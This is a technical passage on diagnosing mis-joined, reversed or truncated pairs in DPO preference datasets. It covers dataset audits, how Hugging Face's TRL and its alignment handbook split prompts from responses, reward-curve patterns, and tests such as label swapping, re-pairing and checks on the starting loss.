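*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) examined five public DPO datasets, using a separate reward model, FsfairX, to score both responses in each pair. The chosen response scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs in TuluDPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and ORPO (a data mixture that shares its name with a training method). The fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, had fewer mismatches, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easy to spot.

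The reward model can be wrong, so the other 20–30% are not necessarily all reversed pairs. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some of the original choices were arbitrary or involved nearly identical responses. GPT-4's ratings determined the order in UltraFeedback, and mean scores determined it in HelpSteer. A second reward model gave broadly similar results, so the disagreement is less likely to be specific to FsfairX, though the two models could share a bias.

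Even if every disagreement were a real reversal, the reversals wouldn't explain a negative average margin. By the earlier formula for reversed pairs, the average logged margin would still be about 0.34 if 30% of the labels for the same preference were swapped, and about 0.83 if 20% were.

The datasets with many disputed labels also remained useful. Djuhera and colleagues trained two models on each dataset with the same settings. The table shows by how many points DPO changed each model's average score over 14 benchmarks.

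| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TuluDPO | +3.87 | +3.01 |
| ORPO | +2.00 | +1.97 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.30 | +1.84 |
| HelpSteer | +0.35 | +0.47 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | +0.07 | +1.56 |

Code-Preference-Pairs had the fewest disputed labels, but training on it barely changed Llama's average. It contains only coding tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence about the labels themselves.

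Djuhera and colleagues then selected samples from all five datasets to make UltraMix, which is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and beats it on key benchmarks. They chose samples by prompt quality, task type and reward, and found that filtering on prompt quality or reward alone was not enough. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain, if any, came from removing disputed labels.

An audit of this kind would also miss most mis-joined pairs. If a shifted column made "Six" the rejected answer to the question about Australia's capital, the reward model would presumably score it below "Canberra", and the audit would count the pair as correct. A dataset full of such pairs could have a higher agreement rate than a clean one. It would also have large gaps between the chosen and rejected scores, which Djuhera and colleagues interpret as a clearer separation between good and bad responses.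 The audit would catch a stray chosen response, but it would look like a reversed pair.

### Checks on newly built pairs

Developers who build their own pairs can check them before training. Tang used the benchmark's record of correct actions to filter the candidate pairs for the customer-service agent described earlier. The filter removed 57% of the candidates in retail, 26% in airline, 14% in telecom and 12% in banking.

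The filter discards a pair if the successful attempt had already gone wrong before the two attempts diverged, or if the failed attempt's action where they diverged was correct. For example, an agent can look up the right customer record and fail ten steps later, and training on that pair would make a correct action less likely. These are mostly errors in assigning credit or blame. The filter doesn't test whether both actions follow the same history, so its removal rates don't measure how often prompts are mismatched.

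The filter may even skip the pairs with the most doubtful histories. Tang describes it as covering all the pairs, but the published pseudocode applies it only to pairs found by aligning two conversations message by message. The mildly mis-joined pairs, which come from matching similar moments in two attempts, are not filtered. The alignment also treats two database results as the same message if their first 50 characters match, even if they contain different records.

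Tang credits the filter with part of the agent's improvement but didn't train on the unfiltered pairs. The clearest before-and-after comparison is for a problem other than pairing, the missing planning instructions. Training raised the reward after Tang restored them, but Tang also changed other parts of the system between the two versions.

*Q-Reflector* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a check for a real pairing error. Its model uses screenshots from before and after an action on a phone to judge whether the action worked and helped with the task. For each of 880 recorded actions, the researchers sampled five responses from the model and paired those that gave the right verdict with those that gave the wrong one, producing 559 pairs in total.

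They then checked that each pair had its labels the right way round and referred to the right screenshots. A wrong screenshot could turn a correct verdict into an incorrect one, as with the photographs of the spider and the bird. They don't report how many pairs failed, but few should have, because both responses in a pair came from the same input.

### How software finds a missing prompt

Many preference datasets have no separate prompt column. In the Hugging Face discussion *ORPO/DPO dataset clarification*, a user asks why one dataset repeats the question in both the chosen and the rejected entry. Another user, lewtun, replies that most preference datasets have only those two columns. Training software must then detect where the prompt ends and the response begins.

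Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* documents how version 1.12 of its TRL library separates the prompt from the responses in a preference pair. A function takes the longest opening stretch that the two entries share as the prompt and the rest of each entry as its response.

Hugging Face's *alignment handbook*, a collection of training recipes, uses a different rule in its 0.3.0 development version. It takes all but the last message of the chosen conversation as the prompt, and the last message of each conversation as the responses. The code doesn't check whether the earlier messages in the two conversations match.

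Both rules give the same result for an ordinary row with one question and two answers. They differ if someone has joined two unrelated entries:

- Chosen entry: "What is the capital of Australia?", followed by "Canberra".
- Rejected entry: "How many legs does a spider have?", followed by "Six".

| Software | Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRL | Empty | The Australia question and "Canberra" | The spider question and "Six" |
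| Alignment handbook | The Australia question | "Canberra" | "Six" |

The handbook's rule produces a mis-joined pair with the stray response on the rejected side. It also drops the spider question, and the processed row looks normal unless someone reads the rejected answer.

TRL's rule makes the questions part of the responses. If $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the texts of the two questions and $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt, the margin becomes

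$$\big[\hat r(A, \text{Canberra}) - \hat r(B, \text{Six})\big] + \big[\hat r(\varnothing, q_A) - \hat r(\varnothing, q_B)\big].$$

The left bracket is the cross-prompt margin. The right bracket trains the model to make the Australia question more likely and the spider question less likely. The chosen and rejected sides now share a prompt, so the normaliser cancels, but no judge compared these two combinations of question and answer.

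If every question appears equally often on the chosen and rejected sides of a shuffled dataset, the gradients that change the questions' likelihood cancel in the first full-dataset step, for the same reason that re-pairing leaves that step unchanged. If the chosen and rejected answers come from different prompts, these gradients don't cancel, and the model also learns which questions to expect.

An empty prompt may stop the run, because later code may require at least one message in the prompt. Plain text offers less protection, because if both entries begin with "Question:", that word becomes the prompt and training can go ahead. This error is still easier to spot than one made under the handbook's rule, which leaves sensible-looking prompts instead of a column that repeats "Question:".

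Adding a prompt column doesn't always avoid the handbook's rule. The code uses the column only if it contains a list of messages. If the column contains plain text, the code ignores it and splits the chosen conversation as before. Even a valid prompt column doesn't show that both responses belong to the same prompt. If the rejected column is shifted by one row, each row still has one prompt and two responses, but the rejected response comes from a different row.

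Converting a mis-joined dataset for use with an unpaired loss doesn't repair it either. A Hugging Face function splits each pair into two labelled examples and gives both the row's prompt. "Six" is then labelled as a bad answer to the question about Australia. If the stray response was the chosen one, "Eight" is labelled as a good answer to that question, and a loss such as KTO would train the model to give it.

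### Conversations that diverge before the last reply

In longer conversations, the two entries can start with the same question and then differ. For example, both might begin with the user asking for the capital of Australia. In the chosen conversation, the model answers "Canberra", the user asks "How many people live there?", and the model says "About half a million". In the rejected conversation, the model answers "Sydney", the user asks the same follow-up question, and the model says "About five million".

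| Software | Prompt ends after | What happens to "Sydney" | What "About five million" follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRL | The first question | Part of the rejected response | "Sydney" |
| Alignment handbook | The follow-up question | Dropped from the data | "Canberra" |

The handbook's rule makes another mis-joined pair. "About five million" was a reasonable estimate for Sydney, but in the new pair it is a claim about Canberra. The label is still correct because the estimate is far too high for Canberra, but the loss no longer penalises the original mistake of calling Sydney the capital. Comparing only the last user message wouldn't reveal the problem, because both conversations contain the same follow-up question.

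TRL's rule keeps the mistake in the training data and leaves both responses under the same prompt. It also makes the user's follow-up question part of each response. Unless the trainer masks that question, the loss counts it as model output. If the judge compared only the final replies, the label covers more text than the judge assessed.

Users can easily confuse the two rules. In *ORPO/DPO dataset clarification*, lewtun says the handbook uses the first message as the prompt and the remaining messages as the responses, which would split this example the same way TRL does. But the handbook's 0.3.0 development version splits off the last message instead, as does the handbook code that a user quotes in another Hugging Face discussion, *What is the correct way to parse data for DPO?*. The two methods give the same split only when a conversation has one question and one answer.

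### How the choice of prompt can move the reward curves

If two conversations are identical up to the final reply, it makes no difference to the loss where the software ends the prompt. This follows from the way a language model assigns probabilities. Let $s$ be some text that both entries share, such as an earlier answer and a follow-up question. If the software counts $s$ as part of the response $y$ and not of the prompt $x$, the implicit reward splits into two parts:

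$$\hat r(x,\ s\,y) = \hat r(x,\ s) + \hat r(x\,s,\ y).$$

The term $\hat r(x, s)$ is the same for the chosen and rejected responses, so it cancels from the margin. The loss and its gradient are therefore unchanged, provided the software tokenises the text the same way.

The logged rewards do change, because each now includes $\hat r(x, s)$. For example, if $\beta = 0.1$ and training raises the log-likelihood of the shared text by 10, both logged rewards rise by 1.

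| Text counted as the response | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final reply only | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Shared text and final reply | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

In the bottom row, the rejected reward is positive although the rejected reply itself has become less likely. This can also happen when a dataset has a prompt column and repeats the prompt in both entries. If that column contains a list of messages, Hugging Face's handbook code leaves both entries unchanged, so the repeated question counts as part of each response. The rejected curve can therefore rise on a correctly paired dataset just because of where the software ends the prompt. The margin is the same in both rows, so the position of that boundary can't explain a run in which the margin shrinks.

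## Tests that separate a pairing error from other causes

Training curves alone can't identify a pairing error, because the likelihood of rejected responses can rise when the pairs are correct and fall as expected when they are mis-joined. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding. Several need a few hundred *trusted pairs*, which are held-out examples that someone has built from the raw source, without the script that joined the training data, and then read.

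### Reading the pairs

The easiest check is to remove the two responses from each row and compare the prompt tokens that remain on each side, which doesn't require running a model. The two lists should be identical. A difference suggests a cross-prompt pair, although a timestamp in the system prompt can also cause one. If the rejected column has shifted, the prompts still match, so someone still has to read the responses.

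It's best to read the pairs as the model receives them, decoded from tokens back into text. If a fraction $f$ of the rows is faulty, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen rows all look fine is $(1-f)^n$. A fully shuffled column is therefore obvious after a few rows. At a 10% error rate, 30 rows will all look fine only about 4% of the time, but detecting a 1% error rate with similar confidence takes about 300 rows.

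Decoding also reveals truncation. By default, Hugging Face's trainer keeps the first 1,024 tokens of prompt and response together, so a 1,000-token prompt leaves 24 tokens for each response. If the two responses open with the same 24 tokens, they become identical, their gradients cancel, and the pair's loss stays at 0.693 for the whole run.

A deprecated trainer option keeps the end of an overlong sequence rather than the start, which can damage a correct pair. For example, if the limit is 1,024 tokens and the prompt has 900, a chosen response of 100 tokens fits, but a rejected response of 400 causes the first 276 tokens of its prompt to be cut, so the two responses follow different prompts.

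The reference model can be used to check the whole dataset for mis-joined pairs. The test computes each rejected response's log-probability under its own row's prompt, the prompts of the neighbouring rows, and a random prompt. In clean data, most responses should be likeliest under their own prompt. If they are likelier under the previous row's prompt, the column of rejected responses has probably shifted. If they are no likelier under their own prompt than under a random one, the column has probably been shuffled. Stock refusals weaken the signal because they fit almost any prompt. This test follows from the definition of a mis-joined pair and isn't an established practice. It can't detect cross-prompt pairs, because each response in them keeps its own prompt.

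### The starting loss

Before the first update, the loss should be ln 2, or about 0.693. By default, Hugging Face's trainer first reports the average loss over the first ten steps, which may already be lower, so it's worth turning on first-step logging or running an evaluation before training.

A starting loss other than 0.693 usually means that the trained model and the reference model don't match numerically. Someone may have supplied a different reference model, resumed from a checkpoint, or left dropout on. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and Hugging Face disables it by default. The loss could start below 0.693 if the reference is the original base model and the trained model has already been fine-tuned on the chosen responses.

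The starting value depends on the loss. A hinge loss starts at 1, and the two logistic terms of BCO add up to 1.386 at the start. Adding a likelihood term raises the starting value.

The starting loss can reveal that responses have been matched with the wrong reference log-probabilities. This can happen when training code computes those values in advance to save memory and a custom script then reorders the rows. Two pairs might then begin with margins of 3 and −3 instead of zero, giving an average loss of 1.55. A normal starting loss suggests that the reference values are matched correctly but, as noted earlier, doesn't show that the responses are paired correctly.

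### Two rewards and one margin by hand

The next step is to plot the chosen and rejected implicit rewards separately, next to the raw log-probabilities. The raw values matter because one optional setting in Hugging Face's trainer can make the rejected reward appear to rise even when the model has not changed.

That setting is off by default. When it is on, the trainer updates the reference every 512 steps, making it 60% current model and 40% old reference. If log-likelihoods changed linearly with the parameters, every implicit reward would shrink to 40% of its previous value. A chosen reward of −3 would become −1.2 and a rejected reward of −5 would become −2. The rejected curve would jump upwards and the margin would drop from 2 to 0.8, even though the raw log-probabilities of both responses hadn't changed.

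Recomputing one margin by hand tests whether the trainer scored the text that the developer intended. The loss needs only four numbers per pair, as the short code in Lambert's lecture shows. For example:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability, trained model | −110 | −130 |
| Log-probability, reference model | −112 | −125 |
| Implicit reward at $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.2 | −0.5 |

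An independent calculation of the log-probabilities should start from the raw prompt and response, not from the trainer's processed row. If the trainer's log-probability for the rejected response matches only when that response follows another row's prompt, the response was paired with the wrong prompt. If no prompt reproduces the trainer's value, truncation or a different chat template is more likely. If all four log-probabilities (for the chosen and rejected responses under the policy and reference models) agree but the margins don't, the error is in the margin arithmetic.

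A low ranking accuracy is normal and is not a sign of bad pairing. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, define *ranking accuracy* as the share of pairs for which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. It's easy to measure this by accident instead of the accuracy in the training log, which compares how much the two responses' probabilities have changed from the reference model. They found that most leading preference-tuned models had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common datasets. Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 42% on one of them, where perfect optimisation would have given about 99% at a typical $\beta$.

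The weight on a pair can fall while the model still ranks the two responses in the wrong order, because the reference model often starts out preferring the rejected response. Yuan, Yu and colleagues call this "premature satisfaction" in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. Suppose the reference makes the rejected response $e^{20}$ times as likely as the chosen one, and training cuts this to $e^5$, or about 148 times. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is already 1.5 and the pair weight has dropped to 0.18.

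### Overfitting a pair and swapping its labels

One test is to train on a single pair with a small learning rate, no momentum and no extra loss terms. As shown earlier, such a step can't shrink the pair's margin, even if the responses are badly matched. If the margin does shrink, the cause is a coding error or too large a step rather than the pairing. If it stays at zero, the two responses are probably identical after truncation.

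A model trained on only a handful of pairs should reach a loss close to zero. This is a common check when debugging neural networks, but passing it is weak evidence that the pairing is correct, because mis-joined pairs are easier to fit than correct ones. A loss that levels off above zero suggests contradictory labels. For instance, the average loss on a pair and its reversed copy can't fall below 0.693. The test is more informative if it also tracks a response that isn't in the training pairs. For example, after training with "Canberra" as the chosen response and "Six" as the rejected one, one can check whether "Sydney" has become more likely.

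Swapping the labels reverses the gradient at the start of training. One small step with the original labels and one with swapped labels, both from the same checkpoint, should therefore change each log-likelihood by equal and opposite amounts. If the log-likelihood of the originally rejected response rises both times, the cause is probably an added likelihood term or a large step. This prediction also follows from the derivations. The test checks the loss and can't detect mismatched pairs, because their changes also reverse when the labels are swapped.

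A longer swapped run tests the labels, but only the margins should mirror the original. When chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently and the model can set each probability freely, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* derives the optimum as

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. Swapping the labels turns the fraction upside down. Take three responses that are equally likely under the reference, with fractions of 2, ½ and 1, and let $\beta = 1$. Their probabilities become 0.57, 0.14 and 0.29, and with swapped labels 0.14, 0.57 and 0.29. The third response falls from 0.33 to 0.29 in both runs, so a curve that moves the same way after a swap isn't necessarily a fault.

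If the margins on the trusted pairs grow in the swapped run and shrink in the original one, most of the training labels are probably reversed. The same result could occur if the trusted and training sets were labelled by different standards of quality, for example if one judge liked long answers and the other didn't.

### Re-pairing the data on purpose

A test that takes more compute is to shuffle the rejected responses across pairs, keeping each with its own prompt, and compare this run with the original. As shown earlier, the first-step gradient over the full dataset should be exactly the same in both runs. If it differs, the software may be discarding the rejected responses' prompts and joining those responses to the wrong ones. If the comparison uses only one minibatch, the shuffle has to stay within it.

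The later steps show how much the pairing mattered. Both runs need to be evaluated on the same trusted pairs, because their training margins compare different pairs of responses. Both also need several random seeds, because small differences in score can be noise. If the runs end up about equal, the original pairing carried little information. The data may already have been shuffled, which the prompt checks would reveal, or the rejected responses may affect training in much the same way whichever chosen responses they are paired with.

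Cai and colleagues tried a harsher version with coding tasks. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on 24,248 prompts, each with a verified solution as the chosen response and a failed solution from a smaller model as the rejected response. They then moved the failed solutions to other prompts, so that every pair was mismatched. At every model size, the moved solutions still worked better as rejected responses than gibberish of the same length, even when the researchers also scrambled their code tokens. Gibberish added little beyond further training on the chosen responses.

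Their explanation splits a response's features into a part that depends only on the response and a part that depends on how it fits the prompt. Moving responses between prompts doesn't change the average of the first part. In these data, that part includes what failed code generally looks like, and learning from it evidently helped. A good benchmark score therefore can't rule out a pairing error, because a model can learn something useful even if every rejected response is paired with the wrong prompt.

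### Fresh samples from the reference model

For data that the reference model wrote itself, a piece of mathematics rules out some combinations of curves. *From r to Q* (2024), a later analysis of DPO, looks at the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the reference model. By the definition of the KL divergence,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) \le 0.$$

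The average can't be positive. In the earlier example, "Canberra" rose from 0.50 to 0.60, "Sydney" fell from 0.40 to 0.30, and everything else stayed at 0.10. The average log-ratio is 0.5 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.75, or about −0.024.

Now suppose the reference model writes two responses to each prompt and a judge labels one chosen and the other rejected, with nothing thrown away. Together they are still an ordinary sample from the reference. Write $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$ for the two average implicit rewards and $K$ for the average KL divergence over the prompts. Then

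$$\tfrac12(\bar r_w + \bar r_l) = -\beta K, \qquad \bar r_w - \bar r_l = -2\beta K - 2\bar r_l.$$

If the average rejected reward is positive, the average margin must be negative. For example, when $\bar r_l = 0.3$ and $\beta K = 0.1$, the average chosen reward is −0.5 and the average margin is −0.8. On such data, the average chosen and rejected rewards can't rise together, and a positive average rejected reward is always a failure.

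To use this as a test, sample two new responses from the reference model for each held-out prompt, label them by the original method, and score them under both models. The test is derived here from the identity. The result can come out in three ways, apart from sampling error:

- **The combined average is positive.** Correct scoring can't produce this. The code may be scoring responses under prompts they weren't written for, using a different chat template, or comparing against the wrong reference.
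- **The combined average is negative but the rejected average is positive.** Training has favoured what the judge rejects. Reversed labels or stray chosen responses could do this, but so could interference from other pairs.
- **Both the combined and the rejected averages are negative.** The rise in the training log then comes from those particular responses and hasn't carried over to new ones.

The identity holds for each prompt separately, so it doesn't depend on which rejected response is paired with which chosen one. It therefore can't distinguish a correct pair from a cross-prompt pair.

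The identity fails in several common situations. Training pairs stop being a fresh sample once the model has learnt from them. A few thousand long responses have almost no total probability, so a model can memorise them all and make every one more likely. The identity also fails when responses are selected. Suppose the reference model generates eight responses and the developer keeps only the best and the worst. If the log-ratio is 3 for the best, 1 for the worst and −1 for each of the other six, the average is −0.25 over all eight but 2 over the two kept. Sampling settings that favour likely words cause a similar bias, because training can raise the probability of the model's most likely outputs while lowering that of its typical ones.

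Responses from people or other models aren't covered. This may explain why both likelihoods could rise on held-out summaries in the Mistral run described earlier. *From r to Q* reports results for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on the same summarisation data, with and without supervised training first. With supervised training, both implicit rewards fell and the margin grew. Without it, the average reward had no clear trend and the chosen reward stayed above zero.

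*From r to Q* also argues that the chosen reward should fall whenever developers have first fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses, because the reference model then generates roughly those responses. The match is only approximate, since fine-tuning never reproduces the distribution of the chosen responses exactly.

### Measuring overlap between responses

If the prompts are sound and the likelihoods of both the chosen and rejected responses fall, the responses may be too similar. Razin and colleagues derived a score that tests for this and predicts likelihood displacement, using a single forward pass over the dataset. Comparing only the last hidden state of each response didn't predict displacement.

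The raw score depends partly on response length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the dot products between hidden states were positive, so a long rejected response pushes the score up. In an extreme case where every hidden state is the same vector of length 1, a chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 score 100 × 150 − 100² = 5,000. Swapping the lengths gives −7,500. Averaging the hidden states instead of adding them gives zero in both cases. Razin and colleagues used a length-normalised version to filter their refusal data, and keeping the lowest-scoring 15% of pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%. When they kept more than 15%, the drop in refusals returned.

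A high score suggests that the two responses in a pair overlap, rather than that one belongs to a different prompt. An unusual cluster of low scores might indicate mis-joined pairs, since an off-topic response has less in common with the response it is paired with, but nobody appears to have tested the score for this purpose.

Reward calibration, a method proposed by Chen, Wu and colleagues that rescales gradients, offers a check that doesn't change the pairs. In one of their DPO runs the chosen likelihood drifted downwards, and calibration steadied the curves while preserving the margin. It changed little on Qwen2.5-7B, which was already fairly stable. If calibration stops the likelihood of a rejected response from rising, an imbalance between the chosen and rejected gradients is a likely cause. Mismatched pairs can have unbalanced gradients too, so this result doesn't rule out a pairing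 error.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Tang found that a positive chosen reward was the best sign of a healthy run, so a simple rule is to favour checkpoints with a positive chosen reward. Selecting by margin or accuracy would have led to the wrong choice. Of the three configurations Tang lists, the one that lost the ability to handle airline and retail tasks had the largest margin and the highest accuracy, at 94%, against 93% for the deployed version.

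The evidence comes from one model and one small dataset, and the 16 configurations vary several settings at once. The rule also suits Tang's data better than some other datasets. The chosen actions came from the agent's own successful attempts, so a negative reward meant that the agent had become less likely to repeat something that worked. But if the chosen responses are an ordinary sample from the reference model, the sampling identity implies that their average reward will be negative on new examples even in a good run.

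Averages can hide responses that move in opposite directions, so it helps to save each response's log-ratio after the first epoch. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch of DPO kept falling in each of the next three. With the paper's alternative loss, 4.21% did. Waiting for a fallen chosen response to recover under DPO would almost never have helped in that experiment. The finding doesn't cover rejected responses that become more likely.

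### Curve patterns and what to test next

In this table, "margin" means the average over the training pairs unless it says otherwise.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls, margin grows | Normal training; stray rejected responses; labels all reversed | Margins on trusted pairs |
| Both fall, margin grows | Similar responses; reference fine-tuned on the chosen responses | Similarity score, then read samples from the model |
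| Both rise, margin grows | Responses from people or other models; shared text counted as part of the response | Recompute rewards for the final reply only |
| Rejected rises, margin falls below zero, loss exceeds 0.693 | Sign error; step too large; added likelihood term | Overfit one pair without extra terms |
| Margin grows, but shrinks on trusted pairs | Reversed or mis-joined pairs; interference between pairs; memorisation | Score responses under neighbouring prompts, then re-pair |
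| Good and bad answers on one topic rise together | Different mix of prompts on the chosen and rejected sides | Count topics on each side |
| Both rewards jump towards zero at regular intervals | Trainer updating the reference model | Raw log-probabilities |
| Loss stays at 0.693 | Responses identical after truncation; no effective updates | Read decoded pairs, then check the gradient |
| Loss drops almost to zero very early | Off-topic rejected responses; a difference in style that gives away the label | Read decoded pairs, then score them under other prompts |
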